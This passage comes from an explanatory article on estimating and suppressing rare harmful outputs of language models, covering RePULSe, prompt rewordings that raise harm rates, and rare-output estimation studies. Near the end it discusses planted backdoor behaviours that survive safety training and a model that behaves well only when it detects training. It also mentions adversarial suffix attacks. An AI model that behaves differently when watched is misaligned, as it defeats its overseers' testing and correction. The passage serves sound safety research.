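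The most informative comparison replaced RePULSe's learned proposal with the model itself. With unlimited samples, both versions would follow the same gradient. RePULSe did better, so the improvement must come from sampling bad outputs more often rather than penalising them more heavily. Plain REINFORCE with an extra penalty on low rewards also had a worse trade-off than RePULSe.

RePULSe needs samples from two models at every step, which roughly doubles the computation. To account for this, Zhao and colleagues gave every method the same total number of samples, so the main model got half as many updates under RePULSe. RePULSe's advantage was larger when all methods had the same number of updates. But the advantage depends on training for long enough that further ordinary updates bring little benefit. With a weaker KL penalty, which makes training take longer, RePULSe was far behind the standard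 methods that had twice as many updates. Zhao and colleagues expect it to overtake them with enough computation, but lacked the resources to test this.

They also doubt whether the method will scale easily. The proposal has to keep exploring while the model changes, and the small models and strong KL penalties may have made this easier than it would be in practice. A well-trained model is a harder case because $q$ usually starts as a copy of it and so produces few bad outputs at first. If only one response in a million is bad, $q$ has almost nothing to learn from. The factor $e^{-\beta r}$ helps somewhat, since it can guide $q$ from mediocre outputs towards worse ones before $q$ has found a truly bad one. A target with a strict threshold gives no such guidance and did worse.

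The tests were not designed to detect one-in-a-million failures. For the billion-parameter model, each setting had five runs of 10,000 test responses. Those 50,000 responses would have only a 5 per cent chance of containing such a failure.

Another drawback is that $q$ is a model trained to behave badly. Zhao and colleagues note that a capable version could do serious harm if someone stole or released it.

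### What the reward model leaves out

RePULSe searches only for outputs that the reward model scores low. If the reward model gives a harmful reply a reward of 1 instead of −1, then with $\beta = 10$ the reply's weight in the target is about 500 million times too small, and a better proposal does not fix this.

The opposite mistake is to spend effort suppressing nonsense. Reward models give low scores to nonsense as well as to harmful text, and for ordinary prompts the proposal tended to produce more nonsensical answers than harmful ones. When asked how to clear a drain, for instance, it gave a garbled description of a plunger. Lowering the probability of such text does no harm, but it does not make the chatbot safer.

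The tests on the two larger models used the same reward model to guide training and to classify outputs as bad. Zhao and colleagues chose the reward thresholds after reading samples, and most outputs below them were egregiously bad. They accept that these strict thresholds miss some undesirable outputs. An independent judge would have shown how much of the improvement extended beyond that reward model's scores.

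### Rare outputs and untried prompts

All these methods start from a prompt that somebody has supplied. The overall rate of bad outputs also depends on which prompts users type:

$$P(\text{bad}) = \sum_x D(x)\, P(\text{bad} \mid x),$$

where $D(x)$ is the share of users' prompts that are $x$. Suppose a chatbot has a one-in-a-million chance of a bad answer to every prompt. A second chatbot always answers badly to one prompt in a million and never to the others. The overall rates are equal, but a better proposal for the outputs helps only with the first chatbot. For the second, developers have to find the prompt.

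A prompt that elicits harmful answers can be hard to find even when it differs only slightly from a known prompt. Angell and colleagues had another language model write 25 harmless-looking rewordings of each of 309 requests. Rewording a request often changed the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated probability of answering harmfully was about one in a million when it was asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19 per cent for a rewording with almost the same meaning. This example is extreme because it uses the riskiest of 25 versions, and the smallest estimates are uncertain. Ordinary sampling still confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful answers sooner.

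Angell and colleagues could accurately predict the highest risk among these rewordings from the estimates for 30 per cent of them, with the rest held out. If $F(\tau)$ is the share of prompts whose risk is at most $\tau$, the chance that at least one of $n$ new prompts exceeds $\tau$ is $1 - F(\tau)^n$. This works if the new prompts come from the same distribution as the old ones, as they did here because the random split usually put rewordings of the same request in both groups. The method would not predict the risk from a kind of request that nobody had thought to include.

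Suppressing rare outputs may still give some protection against new prompts. Zhao and colleagues attacked their trained models with a program that searches for a ten-token string that makes the model give a harmful answer when added to a prompt. RePULSe appeared to lower the success rate of these attacks, but the test used only ten prompts.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied the second chatbot's problem. Their model always outputs its most likely token, so only the input is random. They tested methods for estimating how often a particular token is output when its true probability is between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4 billion random inputs, but allowed each method only about 65,000. The table shows the typical factor by which the estimates were wrong, calculated from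 the average squared error on a logarithmic scale.

| Method | One-layer model | Two-layer model | Four-layer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same best guess for every token | 13 | 14 | 14 |
| Bell curve fitted to the model's logits | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| Recombined parts of hidden vectors | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling, input tokens chosen independently | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Importance sampling with MCMC over whole inputs | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

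Importance sampling did best, and MCMC had the advantage in the largest model, where the effect of one token depends more on the others. These figures somewhat overstate how well the methods performed, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that developers would not know those probabilities in practice. Without the adjustment, both kinds of importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens because they found no input that produced them. The method that recombines hidden vectors avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially for the rarest tokens. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which runs Markov chains on hidden vectors instead of text, was closer to the true probabilities on average but varied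 more from token to token. The method that overestimates may be the better choice if missing a danger is much worse than a false alarm.

Wu and Hilton note that training a model to lower an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, in which developers search for prompts that cause bad outputs and train on them. This can't help when they find no such prompts. Training could in principle lower an estimate based on hidden vectors even when nobody knows a prompt that triggers the behaviour, because computing that estimate requires no example. As an extreme case, they describe a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is infeasible, but estimating how often that hash occurs is easy, because the outputs behave like random numbers.

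In some experiments, researchers planted bad behaviours that only certain prompts evoked, and the behaviours survived safety training on other prompts. Wu and Hilton discuss the related possibility that a model might behave well only when it detects signs that it is in training. They suggest testing such a model on a distribution wide enough to include, with some small probability, any input it could receive in use. That probability may be very small. If the trigger is a particular string of ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, a random string matches it about once in $10^{47}$ tries. The rarest events in Wu and Hilton's experiments had a probability of about one in $10^9$.
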